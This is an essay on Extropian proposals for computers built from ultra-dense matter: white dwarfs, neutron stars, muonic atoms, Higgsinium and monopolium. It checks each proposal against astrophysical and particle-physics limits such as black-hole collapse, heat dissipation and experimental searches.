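A computer spread around a star has ample power and cooling, but its messages take minutes or days to arrive. Several Extropians preferred to pack the machine into matter far denser than any on Earth. Dead stars contain such matter, which is from about a million to hundreds of trillions of times as dense as water. If someone could make components from it, vastly more of them would fit into each cubic centimetre, and signals would travel much shorter distances.

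A white dwarf is the core that remains when a star like the Sun runs out of fuel. Gravity has crushed its atoms together until the electrons are no longer bound to particular nuclei. Two electrons cannot share a quantum state, so squeezing them into less space forces some into states of higher energy, which creates a pressure that resists further squeezing. Physicists call matter supported by this pressure degenerate. The pressure does not depend on heat, so the star keeps its size even after it has gone cold.

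Electrons cannot support a stellar core heavier than about 1.44 solar masses. When such a core collapses, most of its electrons and protons merge into neutrons, and it can become a neutron star. A neutron star is about 24 kilometres across and, through most of its volume, at least as dense as an atomic nucleus. The Extropians called this matter neutronium.

### Bits in a white dwarf

As a white dwarf cools, its nuclei, mostly carbon and oxygen, settle into a lattice surrounded by electrons. Sandberg suggested storing data in the lattice by using carbon-12 as 0 and carbon-13, which is also stable and has one more neutron, as 1. He put the greatest possible density at 10²⁹ bits per cubic centimetre. At white dwarf density, a cubic centimetre of carbon weighs about a million grams and contains 5 × 10²⁸ nuclei. One bit per nucleus therefore gives half his figure, but still ten million times the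 density of the molecular memory in Zeus. A white dwarf with the mass of the Sun could hold 10⁵⁶ bits.

The lattice would store data reliably because carbon at this density stays solid up to about two million kelvins. A crystal of this kind melts when kT rises above roughly 1/175 of the electrical energy between neighbouring nuclei.

Writing and reading the data would be much harder. To change a bit, a machine would have to swap one nucleus for another, or add or remove a neutron, deep inside a star. Neighbouring nuclei are 2.7 × 10⁻¹² metres apart, nearly 60 times closer than the atoms in diamond, so picking out one of them with light would take gamma rays. Conventional circuits would not work there, because they depend on chemical bonds and on the difference between wires and insulators, and the free electrons make the whole star one continuous metal.

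Sandberg was less sure about processing than about storage. He proposed a quantum-dot cellular automaton that uses the spin of carbon-13 nuclei, which makes each nucleus a tiny magnet. Each cell influences its neighbours, and the designer lays out the cells so that the pattern with the lowest energy represents the answer. This works only if the influence between neighbours is stronger than thermal noise. For two carbon-13 nuclei at white dwarf spacing, the direct magnetic coupling is about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁵ joules, which equals the thermal energy kT at 0.02 kelvins. Space is at 3 kelvins, and the coolest known white dwarfs have surfaces at a few thousand. The free electrons might carry a stronger influence between the nuclei, but it would have to be more than a hundred times stronger than the direct coupling even in a star that had cooled to the temperature of space.

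Others on the list saw white dwarfs mainly as a source of carbon. Bradbury (2000), in *Computronium Limits*, compared them to gold in the hills, though a builder would have to import hydrogen for fuel. Charlie Stross, later a well-known science fiction novelist, had asked whether a computer could move straight into a burnt-out white dwarf. Bradbury thought not, because he mistakenly believed the atoms in such a star had a fairly normal structure. Degenerate matter stays degenerate as it cools, and a cold star would make a better memory than a hot one.

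### Soup or crystal

In August 1997 the list debated whether neutron star matter has enough structure to compute with. Clemmensen (1997), in *Setting the controls for the sun*, said he took the idea from *Dragon's Egg*, Robert Forward's novel about life on a neutron star. He recognized that the idea depended on whether the matter was a "neutron soup", a "neutron crystal" or something like very small atoms. Atoms would allow some form of chemistry, and a crystal might be usable, but a soup might have too little structure.

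Sandberg (1997), in *Setting the controls for the sun*, had already warned that neutronium might be too fuzzy to sustain any structure. Two days later Sandberg said its most likely state was a superfluid, a liquid that flows without friction. The writer Damien Broderick (1997), in *Neuron stars*, pointed out that the interior might also contain kaons or strange matter, whose behaviour nobody could predict.

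Astronomers now think that a neutron star contains both crystal and fluid, at different depths. *Probing neutron star interiors and the properties of cold ultra-dense matter* (Basu, Graber and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence, and the table is based on it.

| Layer | Density (g/cm³) | State of the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Outer crust | up to 4 × 10¹¹ | solid lattice of nuclei in a sea of electrons |
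| Inner crust | 4 × 10¹¹ to about 2 × 10¹⁴ | lattice of neutron-rich nuclei with superfluid neutrons between them |
| Outer core | above 2 × 10¹⁴ | liquid of superfluid neutrons and superconducting protons |
| Inner core | up to about ten times the density of a nucleus | unknown, perhaps quark matter |

The crust takes up only about a tenth of a neutron star's radius, according to *Nuclear Pasta and Crustal Quasi-Periodic Oscillations in Neutron Star* (2026), and nearly all the mass is in the core, so most of the star is fluid.

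The solid crust of a neutron star may be very strong. The physicist Charles Horowitz simulated the crust on a computer, according to a news report posted to the Extropians' successor list under the title *neutron star crusts*. He attributed giant flares from some neutron stars to starquakes, and argued that only a very strong crust could break so violently. Strength is useful in a building material, but quakes of this size would threaten anything built in the crust.

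At the bottom of a neutron star's crust, the nuclei are so close together that they merge into larger shapes. Repulsion between protons tends to split the matter into small pieces, while surface tension tends to join it into large ones. Together, these effects produce rods, sheets and tubes that physicists call nuclear pasta. In a newly formed neutron star, this layer could be 1.0 to 1.2 kilometres thick, according to *Nuclear pasta in hot neutron-star matter and proto-neutron stars* (2026).

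Nuclear pasta is the best candidate for complex structure near nuclear density, but the evidence for it is mostly theoretical, and the predicted shapes depend on the method of calculation. In *Three-dimensional orbital-free density functional theory description of nuclear pasta* (2026), the shapes varied with the size of the simulated box and its random starting arrangement. *The compressible liquid drop model with curvature included algebraically* (2026) finds that at realistic temperatures, the energies per particle of several shapes differ by less than the thermal energy.

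A memory can use states with nearly equal energies, as the two wells in the Lyon experiment showed. But it also needs a barrier between those states, and comparing the energies of finished shapes cannot show whether one exists.

The liquid core also has some structure. Its rotating superfluid forms thin whirlpools called vortices, and a magnetic field can pass through its superconducting protons in narrow flux tubes. Sandberg thought the vortices and flux tubes were too sparse for a very dense computer, and a rough calculation supports him. In a star that turns ten times a second, the vortices are about 0.04 millimetres apart. In a field of 10⁸ teslas, typical of a young pulsar, the flux tubes are about 4.5 × 10⁻¹² metres apart, which is wider than the spacing between nuclei in a white dwarf.

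Vortices can also stick to the lattice of the crust. Astronomers use this to explain glitches, in which a neutron star suddenly spins faster. In the standard account that Basu and colleagues describe, millions of vortices break loose at once. A memory that stored its bits in the positions of stuck vortices would lose data over large areas during each glitch.

Sandberg's favourite was quark matter, in which neutrons and protons have dissolved into their quarks. He cited a theory in which droplets, rods and sheets of quark matter exist inside nuclear matter. Such a mixture needs a sharp transition between the two, like that between ice and water. Kasza and Wolf (2026), in *Maximal mass of neutron stars constrained by neutron star observations*, note that observations now strongly constrain large transitions of this kind, and they model a smooth change instead. Neutron stars may still contain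 quark matter, but the structured form Sandberg hoped for looks less likely than it did in 1999.

A structure used for computing has to be both stable and addressable, meaning that a machine can write and read each bit separately. No known structure in a neutron star meets both conditions. The crust's lattice is probably stable, but nobody has shown how to address it.

### Squeezed atoms and heavy electrons

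The subject came up again in April 1998, when list member Chuck Kuecker asked how one would tell the parts of the computer apart if everything is neutronium, and whether the material is stable outside a neutron star.

In *A Challenge To All Extropians/Free Martketeers*, Clemmensen (1998) offered the "idle speculation" that the computer could be built in the star's crust, where he pictured atoms with their electrons pressed almost into the nucleus. He conceded that the core would be hard to use. He expected the crust to be a thousand times denser than molecular machinery, and at least a thousand times faster because signals would travel less far. But a thousandfold rise in density brings the parts only ten times closer together, since distance shrinks with the cube root of volume.

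He did not answer the second question, but the answer is no. Gravity holds neutron star matter together, so a lump taken out of the star would fly apart. Free neutrons also decay after about 15 minutes on average. In models, the smallest stable neutron star has roughly a tenth of the Sun's mass, so a builder would have to work in the gravity of a whole star.

In 2000 Stross shared another idea with the list, from a discussion among science fiction readers. A muon is a particle like an electron but 207 times heavier. An atom with muons in place of its electrons would be about 207 times smaller, and diamond made of such atoms would be nearly nine million times denser than ordinary diamond, with much the same chemistry.

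The obstacle is that muons decay in about two microseconds. In the exchange Bradbury quotes, Paul Shocklee suggested surrounding the muons with degenerate electrons. A decaying muon has to produce an electron, which it cannot do if other electrons already fill every state the new one could enter. The same effect stops neutrons from decaying inside a neutron star.

A dense electron gas could not stop the muons in muonic diamond from decaying without destroying the diamond. The electron from a decaying muon can have an energy of up to 53 million electronvolts, so the gas would have to fill every electron state up to that energy. This takes about 6.5 × 10³⁵ electrons per cubic centimetre. With the nuclei needed to balance their charge, the gas would have a density of at least 2 × 10¹² grams per cubic centimetre, some 70,000 times that of muonic diamond. At such densities, neutrons leak out of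 nuclei, and carbon could not survive.

### Brown's shell

Billy Brown, another member of the list, had at first proposed a computer built as a shell around a white dwarf. When Yudkowsky asked some half-serious questions about even stranger materials, Brown replied with a version around a neutron star and gave figures for it.

In *Jupiter brain substrate*, Brown (1999) used Drexler's work to estimate that a molecular computer would run at 10¹⁴ MIPS (million instructions per second) per cubic centimetre. He then assumed that the dense matter would fit 10¹⁶ times as many components into the same space. A shell 10 kilometres in diameter and 10 metres thick has a volume of 3 × 10¹⁵ cubic centimetres, which gives 3 × 10⁴⁵ MIPS. Brown rounded this to 10⁴⁵ MIPS, or 10⁵¹ instructions per second. A signal would cross the machine in less than a millisecond.

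The first problem with Brown's proposal is the star itself. Brown wanted each computer to contain two or three solar masses and measure 10 to 30 kilometres in diameter. Two solar masses have a Schwarzschild radius of 5.9 kilometres, so at a diameter of 10 kilometres they would be a black hole.

Kasza and Wolf estimate that the heaviest possible neutron star has 2.2 to 2.3 solar masses and a radius of 12 kilometres, give or take one. The lower end of this mass range is fairly secure, because astronomers have measured several neutron stars close to two solar masses. *Quantum-Gravity-Inspired Effects in Neutron Stars* (2026) points out that the mass of the heaviest known neutron star, about 2.35 solar masses, is less certain because it depends more on the model used to infer it. In 2019 gravitational-wave detectors recorded an object of 2.59 solar masses that might have been a neutron star.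 If it was, Kasza and Wolf's maximum rises to 2.6 or 2.7 solar masses.

The density is also far too high. On a typical neutron star of 1.4 solar masses, gravity at the surface is about 1.6 × 10¹² metres per second squared. Each electron in iron supports about 2.15 neutrons and protons, and their weight multiplied by a depth of 10 metres gives an energy of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. Degenerate electrons reach that energy at about 5 × 10⁶ grams per cubic centimetre. The bottom of Brown's shell would therefore be about as dense as the inside of a white dwarf, which is about 1.5 million times the density of diamond rather than 10¹⁶ times.

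Brown had no estimate for the heat, except that it would have to be measured in Suns. Suppose that each instruction erases one bit at the Landauer limit. The shell warms up until it radiates heat as fast as it produces it:

5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × A × T⁴ = 10⁵¹ × kT ln 2,

where A is the surface area, 3.1 × 10⁸ square metres. The solution is T = 8 × 10⁸ kelvins, and the power is 8 × 10³⁶ watts, or 20 billion Suns. At the density just calculated, an iron lattice melts at about 40 million kelvins, so the computer would be liquid.

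It would also blow itself away. Light pushes on whatever it hits, and above a certain brightness, called the Eddington limit, the push on the gas around an object exceeds the pull of gravity. At distance r from a source of power L, light pushes on each electron with a force of Lσ/(4πr²c), where σ = 6.65 × 10⁻²⁹ square metres is the electron's effective target area. Gravity pulls on the proton that accompanies it with a force of GMm/r², where m is the proton's mass. Setting the two equal removes r:

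L = 4πGMmc/σ.

For 2.25 solar masses, this limit is 2.8 × 10³¹ watts, about 70,000 times the Sun's luminosity. (The formula is for hydrogen; for iron the limit is about twice as high.) Brown's shell would exceed it by a factor of more than 200,000.

The Eddington limit caps the power that any computer covering a neutron star can radiate, whatever its components. At that power, a star of 2.25 solar masses with a radius of 12 kilometres has a surface temperature of 23 million kelvins and can erase at most 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. This rate lies between the figures for Uranos and the Matrioshka brain. Brown's machine could stay within the limit only if no more than one instruction in 8,000 erased a bit.

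Correcting the density is another way to solve the heat problem. If the number of components rises in proportion to density, a shell 10 metres thick on a real neutron star performs about 3 × 10⁴² instructions a second. With one erasure per instruction, its temperature settles near 630,000 kelvins, which is ordinary for the surface of a neutron star, and it gives off 4 percent of the Sun's power. But Uranos could erase almost 3,000 times as many bits using an ordinary star. The neutron star's remaining advantage is shorter delay, since light crosses it in 80 microseconds but takes 17 minutes to cross Uranos.

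### Slow clocks

Gravity slows clocks, so a computer on a neutron star would seem to run slowly to anyone far away. At radius R, a clock runs at √(1 − r/R) times the rate of a distant one, where r is the Schwarzschild radius. Brown dismissed the effect as insignificant.

On a star with a radius of 12 kilometres, the factor is 0.81 for 1.4 solar masses and 0.67 for 2.25. Brown was right about real neutron stars, because losing a third of the speed hardly matters when other parts of the estimate are wrong by factors of billions. But he was wrong about the smallest version of his own star, which has a diameter of 10 kilometres. At that size, a star of 1.5 solar masses would run at a third of normal speed, and a much heavier one would collapse. A third is the lowest possible value at the surface of any non-rotating star, because general relativity allows no stable star with a radius of less than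 9/8 of its Schwarzschild radius.

The same effect might limit how densely it is worth packing a computer. Sandberg (2018), in *Answer to 'computronium and time dilation and Bremermann's limit'*, considered whether there is a density above which adding mass reduces the computing rate seen from outside. In a simplified calculation, if a machine of fixed radius R computes in proportion to its mass M, a distant observer sees a rate proportional to M√(1 − r/R). Since r is proportional to M, this rate peaks when r is two-thirds of R. For a radius of 12 kilometres, the peak comes at 2.7 solar masses, which is more than current estimates allow for a neutron star. Adding mass would therefore keep increasing the observed rate until the machine collapsed.

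A user could also try to use this effect by waiting near the star while a computer far away did the work. To a user on one of the heaviest neutron stars, the computer would seem about 50 percent faster. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) study such schemes in general and argue that physics limits the speedup.

### Chronos

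Sandberg's third design, Chronos, is much larger. Its builders start with a globular cluster, a dense ball of old stars with a mass of 10³⁶ kilograms, or half a million Suns. They steer the stars so that half escape and half fall to the centre. They turn as much of the falling matter as they can into iron, which does not release energy by fusion, and add it to a neutron star. This produces a ball of quark matter with a mass of 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms and a radius of 100 kilometres. Rotation and fast-moving streams of mass are supposed to hold it up.

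At Sandberg's density of 10⁴⁰ bits per cubic centimetre, the ball would hold about 5 × 10⁶¹ bits. If each bit changes once every 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, the timescale of nuclear reactions, Chronos would perform 10⁸⁵ operations a second.

But its Schwarzschild radius is

2 × 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 5 × 10³⁵/(3.00 × 10⁸)² = 7.4 × 10⁸ metres,

or 740,000 kilometres. This is slightly more than the radius of the Sun and 7,400 times the radius of Chronos. The machine would be deep inside a black hole.

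Rotation cannot prevent this. By the formula in Sandberg's paper, an uncharged rotating mass avoids becoming a black hole only if L/Mc is greater than GM/c², where L is its angular momentum. For Chronos, GM/c² is 370,000 kilometres. L/Mc can never exceed the body's radius, which is 100 kilometres for Chronos, because no part of a body can move faster than light. Chronos could therefore have at most 1/3,700 of the spin it needs. Streams moving in opposite directions would not help either, because their energy adds to the mass that gravity acts on. Strong magnetic fields can support extra mass, but only 13 to 29 percent more in the calculations Sandberg cites, and Chronos is more than 100,000 times too heavy.

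Part of the trouble comes from a mistake in units. Sandberg gives the density of neutron stars as 10¹⁷ grams per cubic centimetre, which he correctly converts to 10²⁰ kilograms per cubic metre and uses to set the size of Chronos. The actual density is about 10¹⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, a thousand times less. Freitas (1979) uses the correct unit in *Xenology*, a book that Bradbury consulted during the debate in 2000. *Reconstruction of the Equations of State (EoSs) of Compact Stars* (2025) gives the density of nuclear matter as 2.7 × 10¹⁴ grams per cubic centimetre.

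At the true density of nuclear matter, the ball would have a radius of 760 kilometres, still almost a thousand times too small to avoid collapse. The same error affects the memory estimate. A cubic centimetre of nuclear matter contains 1.6 × 10³⁸ neutrons and protons, so even one bit for each would give only about a sixtieth of Sandberg's 10⁴⁰ bits.

Sandberg's switching speed has a separate problem. He argued that each switch needs an energy of at least ħ divided by the switching time, or quantum noise would obscure the signal. For nuclear matter, he put this at 3.75 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, but his formula gives 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, 700 million times more. That is 26 times the 10⁻¹² joules he assumes for a nuclear bond, enough to tear the component apart. He had used the same reasoning to set a speed limit for molecular computers. Applied to Chronos, it would require components to run at least 26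 times slower.

Heat would restrict the machine further. At 10⁹ kelvins, a ball of this size radiates 7 × 10³⁹ watts, enough to carry away the heat from erasing 7 × 10⁵³ bits a second, so only about one operation in 10³¹ could erase a bit. Even this radiated power is about 2,000 times the Eddington limit for the mass of Chronos.

Sandberg noted that Chronos would be more dispersed than Zeus or Uranos, despite being smaller and denser. Its parts switch so fast that light travels only about the width of a proton in one step. He calculated a delay ratio of 3 × 10²⁰, far above those of the other two.

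Chronos would also need the output of a billion tiny black holes, each turning matter into energy, and would use up the rest of the cluster in a million years. He wrote that "the performance might not be worth the cost" and that a smaller, self-supporting ball would use power more efficiently. He also suggested dividing the mass among many neutron stars orbiting one another, which would give the machine more surface area for cooling.

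### Energy in and heat out

Bradbury raised the problem of cooling again in January 2000. He wrote that replacing the star at the centre of a Matrioshka brain with computing matter would give the highest density, but asked "how do you pump energy in and heat out?" He also complained that Sandberg had carefully avoided discussing what cooling would require.

In *Computronium Limits*, Stross (2000) suggested a dynamo driven by the star's rotation and magnetic field. A neutron star that turns 30 times a second, like the pulsar in the Crab Nebula, has about 2 × 10⁴² joules of rotational energy. Brown's shell would use this up in less than three days. The version with the corrected density could run on it for over three billion years, although a young pulsar's magnetic field slows its rotation much sooner.

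Falling matter is a richer source of energy. Matter that falls onto a neutron star of 1.4 solar masses releases about 19 percent of its rest energy, 27 times as much as fusing the same mass of hydrogen. But it releases this energy as heat on the surface, where the computer is. It also makes the star heavier. If falling matter could power Brown's original shell, the star would pass its maximum mass in a century or two and collapse.

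By November 1999 Brown had changed his design. *Ultimate Limits to Computation* (Brown, 1999) put a small black hole at the centre as a power source, with a thick shell of heat-resistant computing matter around it. Machinery would feed matter into the hole, collect the energy and cool the shell. The energy density this machinery could handle would set the computer's size. Brown proposed building millions of these computers and spreading them over tens of light-years, far enough apart to avoid collapse. He argued that most hard problems do not need close synchronisation between distant parts. If that is so, keeping delays short matters much less, and there is little reason to build with neutron star matter.

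## Computers made of particles never observed

Neutron star matter is the densest material known to exist, but the Extropians imagined denser ones. In May 1999, when Brown joked that a shell of degenerate matter would outdo any Jupiter brain, Yudkowsky replied that neutronium was fine for anyone who didn't care about efficiency, but "Real Powers Use Monopolium." Monopolium would be matter made of magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole.

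Yudkowsky took the idea from "Superdense Computers", the first part of *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction* (Moravec, 1988). The essay appeared in a science fiction paperback series eight months before Harvard University Press published Moravec's book *Mind Children*. The essay's title looks like a joke about the publisher. *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), a reader's report for the press from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, recommended the book but criticized it for wishful thinking about very small computers. In *Moravec article available*, Bradbury (2000) told the list that the essay was online, called its remarks on density "Moravec-over-the-edge", and recommended it to newcomers.

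Moravec had been thinking about such materials for years. His list of *Publications* includes notes on monopoles from July 1979, which give the reasoning behind his figures. Uso later reposted the notes on a role-playing forum, in *Monopoles*.

### Why heavier particles make smaller atoms

Stross's muonic diamond relied on the way an atom shrinks when heavier particles replace its electrons. Bradbury was puzzled that a particle's mass should affect its orbit, because gravity plays no part in holding an atom together.

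The reason is quantum mechanical. Confining a particle of mass m to a region of radius r gives it a kinetic energy of about ħ²/(2mr²), so a heavier particle costs less energy to confine. The attraction of the nucleus contributes an energy of −A/r, where A measures the strength of the attraction. The total is lowest at

r = ħ²/(mA),

which for hydrogen is 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. Doubling the mass of the orbiting particle halves the size of the atom.

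If the nucleus is light enough to move as well, the atom's size depends on the reduced mass of the two particles. Bradbury suggested using electrons and positrons orbiting each other, which he expected to be much smaller than atoms. But a positron has the same mass as an electron, so the reduced mass is half the electron's and the pair is twice as large as a hydrogen atom.

Heavier particles would also make faster components. At the radius that minimizes the energy, the energy is −mA²/(2ħ²), so the atom's binding energy is proportional to m, as is the Margolus-Levitin limit on switching speed. Particles 2,000 times as heavy as electrons would make atoms 2,000 times smaller that could switch 2,000 times faster. Eight billion of these atoms would fit in the space of one ordinary atom.

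### Higgsinium

Higgsinium was the less extreme of Moravec's two materials. In Yudkowsky's summary, it is 10¹⁸ times as dense as water and consists of imitation iron atoms. In each atom, 26 protons take the place of electrons and orbit a nucleus of 26 negatively charged particles called Higgsinos.

That density is hard to reproduce. A proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the atoms would be 1,836 times smaller than iron atoms, which multiplies the density by 6.2 × 10⁹. If a Higgsino weighed as much as 100 protons, each atom would also be 47 times as heavy as an iron atom. Iron is 7.9 times as dense as water, so Higgsinium would be about 2 × 10¹² times as dense as water. For it to be 10¹⁸ times as dense as water, each Higgsino would have to weigh as much as 44 million protons. Either Moravec used other assumptions or there is an error.

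The atoms themselves are also doubtful. By the same formula, the innermost protons would orbit 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres from the centre, which is little more than the radius of a proton. At that distance the strong nuclear force would pull them together. Flambaum and Berengut, in *Black hole atoms*, studied a similar case, in which protons orbit a tiny, negatively charged black hole. They concluded that two or more protons would merge into a nucleus after some had decayed into neutrons. Higgsinium would then lose the separate orbits that its chemistry depends on. It is also unclear what would hold its core together, since the strong force doesn't act on Higgsinos and 26 negative charges repel one another.

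Higgsinos come from supersymmetry, a theory in which every known kind of particle has a partner. They are the partners of the Higgs boson, which CERN discovered in 2012. No experiment has found a Higgsino. In the theory, neutral Higgsinos are part of mixtures called neutralinos, while charged Higgsinos contribute to separate particles called charginos. SkepticJ, a member of a physics forum who had come across Moravec's text, had heard, not quite correctly, that newer versions of the theory lock positive and negative Higgsinos together inside neutralinos, and asked whether Higgsinium was still possible.

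The difficulty for Higgsinium is that in most versions of the theory, the charged Higgsino is slightly heavier than the neutral one and decays into it in well under a billionth of a second. ATLAS, a large detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, has looked for such decays. According to the abstract reposted in *What do we know about Higginson and Gauginos*, the team excluded Higgsinos of up to about 180 proton masses if the charged one is heavier than the neutral one by a third of a proton mass to almost a full proton mass.

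The evidence is stronger against the stable, charged Higgsino that Moravec needed. Such a particle would move slowly through a detector and leave a track. In 2019 ATLAS excluded stable charginos up to about 1,160 proton masses, though the limit is somewhat lower for the Higgsino type, which the collider would produce less often. Stable charged particles left over from the Big Bang should also turn up in water, because a positive one would capture an electron and behave like extremely heavy hydrogen. In 1982 a British team searched for these atoms in enriched heavy water and found none, down to about one in 10²⁸ hydrogen atoms, for masses up to about a thousand protons.

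In January 2000 Yudkowsky told the list to use "Higgs bosons, or better yet magnetic monopoles" instead of muons. He probably meant Higgsinos. A Higgs boson has no electric charge, so it cannot orbit a nucleus, and it lasts about 10⁻²² seconds.

### Monopolium

Cutting a bar magnet in half produces two smaller magnets, each with a north and a south pole. But in 1931 the physicist Paul Dirac showed that quantum mechanics allows isolated poles, called monopoles, if their magnetic charge comes in fixed units. Two monopoles carrying one unit each would attract each other (68.5)², or about 4,700, times as strongly as two electric charges the size of an electron's. Freitas gives a larger factor of 18,000, which he attributes to the Berkeley physicist Paul Price. The two figures agree if each of Price's monopoles carries two units.

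In his 1979 notes, Moravec assumed that the lightest monopole weighs about 1,000 protons, or two million electrons. An atom with such monopoles in place of electrons would be two million times smaller than an ordinary one. He made the nucleus a thousand times heavier than an ordinary nucleus too, which gave

1,000 × (2,000,000)³ ≈ 10²²

times the density of normal matter. He expected monopole computers to run about ten million times as fast as conventional ones, on signals with the frequency of gamma rays.

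The 1988 essay, as Yudkowsky summarises it, puts the density at 10²⁵ times that of water. Because the density rises with the fourth power of the monopole's mass, monopoles only 5.6 times as heavy would account for the increase. Yudkowsky said that a thimbleful would weigh as much as the Moon, which is about right for a large thimble holding seven cubic centimetres.

Moravec's scaling is incomplete, however, because he used the stronger magnetic attraction to calculate the material's strength but not the size of its atoms. The radius depends on A as well as on m, so the atoms should shrink by another factor of 4,700. But an electron in hydrogen moves at about c/137, and this speed rises in proportion to A, so a monopole would have to orbit at 34 times the speed of light, which is impossible. The simple picture of an atom fails for particles that attract each other this strongly. Nobody can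 say whether monopoles would form anything like atoms, so both densities are guesses.

Monopolium also needs two kinds of monopole. Freitas pictured monopole hydrogen as a north pole orbiting a south pole. If the two are each other's antiparticles, they will annihilate, as an electron and a positron do. To avoid this, Moravec supposed that there might be at least two stable kinds that, like protons and electrons, do not annihilate each other. No experiment or established theory gives a reason to expect that such kinds exist.

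### Looking for monopoles

Brown answered Yudkowsky the next day that monopoles apparently don't exist. This fits the evidence, though nobody has proved it. Moravec had relied on press reports from 1975, when Price's group claimed to have found a monopole's track in a detector carried by a balloon. Other physicists soon showed that an ordinary heavy nucleus could have left the track. In 1982 a superconducting loop at Stanford recorded a single signal of the right size for a monopole, but larger detectors never recorded another.

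By then theorists had reason to think that monopoles might be out of reach. *Superheavy Magnetic Monopoles* (Carrigan and Trower, 1982) explains that theories attempting to unify the forces of nature predicted that monopoles formed in the first moments of the Big Bang and were too massive for earlier experiments to detect. In the usual versions, each weighs roughly as much as 10¹⁶ protons, far too heavy for any accelerator to make. IEEE Spectrum's *The Hunt for the Magnetic Monopole* lists places physicists have searched without success, including Antarctic ice, lunar dust, rocks from the ocean floor and polar volcanoes, cosmic rays and colliders. Some crystals contain disturbances that behave like monopoles, but these exist only inside the crystal, so they can't serve as building material.

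Cosmic-ray detectors have set tight limits on how many monopoles reach Earth. The limit reported in 2022 from IceCube, a cubic kilometre of instrumented ice at the South Pole, is about one a year per square kilometre for monopoles moving at more than three-quarters of the speed of light. The heavy monopoles of unified theories would probably move more slowly. The best-known limit on those comes from MACRO, a detector that ran under an Italian mountain until 2000, and it allows about 700 times as many.

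Moravec's monopole, with a mass about 1,000 times the proton's, is light enough for a collider to make. He expected Fermilab, near Chicago, to reach the necessary energy by the late 1980s. The Large Hadron Collider has several times that energy, but its ATLAS and MoEDAL experiments have found no monopoles. Under the usual assumptions about how proton collisions would produce monopoles, these results rule out masses up to roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times the proton's.

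But those assumptions are weak because the magnetic force is too strong for the standard methods of calculation, which is also why the atomic formula failed. Theorists can more reliably calculate how many monopoles should appear when lead nuclei collide, briefly creating enormous magnetic fields that should produce pairs of monopoles from empty space. MoEDAL used this method in 2022 to exclude monopoles of up to about 80 proton masses, and ATLAS later raised the limit to about 130. Moravec's monopole is therefore unlikely, though the most reliable searches have not yet reached its mass.

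Even if monopoles could exist, the builders would have to make them. Creating 14 Earth masses of them from energy would take the Sun's entire output for 600 million years, even if no energy were lost.

### How large a monopolium brain could be

Yudkowsky ended his post with 15 "Questions for Thought and Study". They cover the greatest possible size of a monopolium brain, its computing power and heat, how long a thought would take to cross it, and how a society of such brains would hold together. He wrote that he didn't know enough physics to answer them. He estimated that a brain made from Jupiter would be about a metre wide. He knew that a brain the size of Jupiter would collapse, and added that the solar system and perhaps the galaxy didn't have enough mass to make one. It would take the mass of about seven billion galaxies of a trillion Suns each.

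The first question, about the greatest size, has a short answer. A ball of radius R and density ρ has a mass of 4πR³ρ/3. It becomes a black hole if R is no larger than its Schwarzschild radius, 2GM/c². Putting the mass into that formula and setting the two radii equal gives

R² = 3c²/(8πGρ).

At 10²⁵ times the density of water, or 10²⁸ kilograms per cubic metre, the largest possible ball of monopolium has a radius of 13 centimetres and a mass of 8.5 × 10²⁵ kilograms. This is 14 times the mass of Earth and slightly less than that of Uranus.

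Jupiter has 318 times the mass of Earth. Squeezed to the density of monopolium, it would be 71 centimetres wide, so Yudkowsky had the size about right. But its Schwarzschild radius is 2.8 metres, so the whole brain would lie deep inside a black hole. In May 2000 Bradbury was still unsure whether a computer made of Moravec's materials would be too dense, and thought that fast rotation might solve the problem. It could not do so for Jupiter, because by the test that Chronos failed, a Jupiter of monopolium would need about four times as much spin as a body of its size can have.

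The table applies the formula to other materials.

| Material | Density (water = 1) | Largest radius | Largest mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 4 × 10¹¹ m | 140 million Suns |
| White dwarf matter | 10⁶ | 400,000 km | 140,000 Suns |
| Nuclear matter | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 24 km | 8 Suns |
| Higgsinium | 10¹⁸ | 400 m | 0.14 Suns |
| Monopolium (1979 figure) | 10²² | 4 m | 1.4 Jupiters |
| Monopolium (1988 figure) | 10²⁵ | 13 cm | 14 Earths |

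A computer's greatest possible radius and mass are both inversely proportional to the square root of its density, so matter a hundred times as dense allows a computer at most a tenth as massive. If Moravec's scaling held for the superheavy monopoles of unified theories, the largest possible computer made of them would weigh about 34 kilograms.

Moravec had found this limit twenty years before Yudkowsky asked about it. Uso's copy of Moravec's notes has monopolium collapsing at a radius of six metres and a mass of 10³⁰ grams, while the formula gives 4.0 metres and 2.7 × 10³⁰ grams. Moravec also compares a still denser packing of bare monopoles, which would collapse at a diameter of one metre, with a computer of packed protons, which would collapse at a million metres. Both diameters are about 20 times too large, but their ratio is correct.

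The formula is also too generous, because it assumes that the material can resist any pressure until it becomes a black hole. Yudkowsky's seventh question was whether monopolium has a counterpart to the limit of 1.44 solar masses for white dwarfs. That limit falls with the square of the mass that each pressure-producing particle supports. In a white dwarf, each electron supports about two proton masses, while in monopolium each orbiting monopole would support about 2,000, including its own. The limit would then be a million times lower, or about half the mass of the Earth. This estimate is rough, because it assumes that monopoles obey the same exclusion rule as electrons and ignores their magnetic forces.

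### What the density would buy

A smaller ball would avoid collapse, though at Moravec's 1979 density one 20 centimetres wide would still weigh a little more than half as much as the Moon. Monopolium would save space and time but use mass inefficiently, because each monopole atom weighs a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. A kilogram of it would store a thousandth as much as a kilogram of ordinary matter at the same number of bits per atom. Even the ball weighing as much as 14 Earths would contain at most a seventieth as many atoms as the Earth.

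Heat limits the gain in speed. Moravec thought that monopolium would stay orderly below about a million kelvins. At that temperature the 20-centimetre ball would radiate 7 × 10¹⁵ watts, which would let it erase 7 × 10³² bits a second, about three times as many as Zeus. If its atoms each switched 2 × 10²¹ times a second, two million times Sandberg's limit for molecules, only about one switch in 10³³ could erase a bit.

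Light would cross the ball in two-thirds of a nanosecond, during which each part could take 1.3 trillion steps. On the same nerve-cell comparison that gave almost two years for Zeus, this is equivalent to a thought taking 42 years to cross a melon-sized brain. Shrinking the atoms speeds up each part in proportion, but if the designer then fills the space with more parts, the two sides remain just as far apart.

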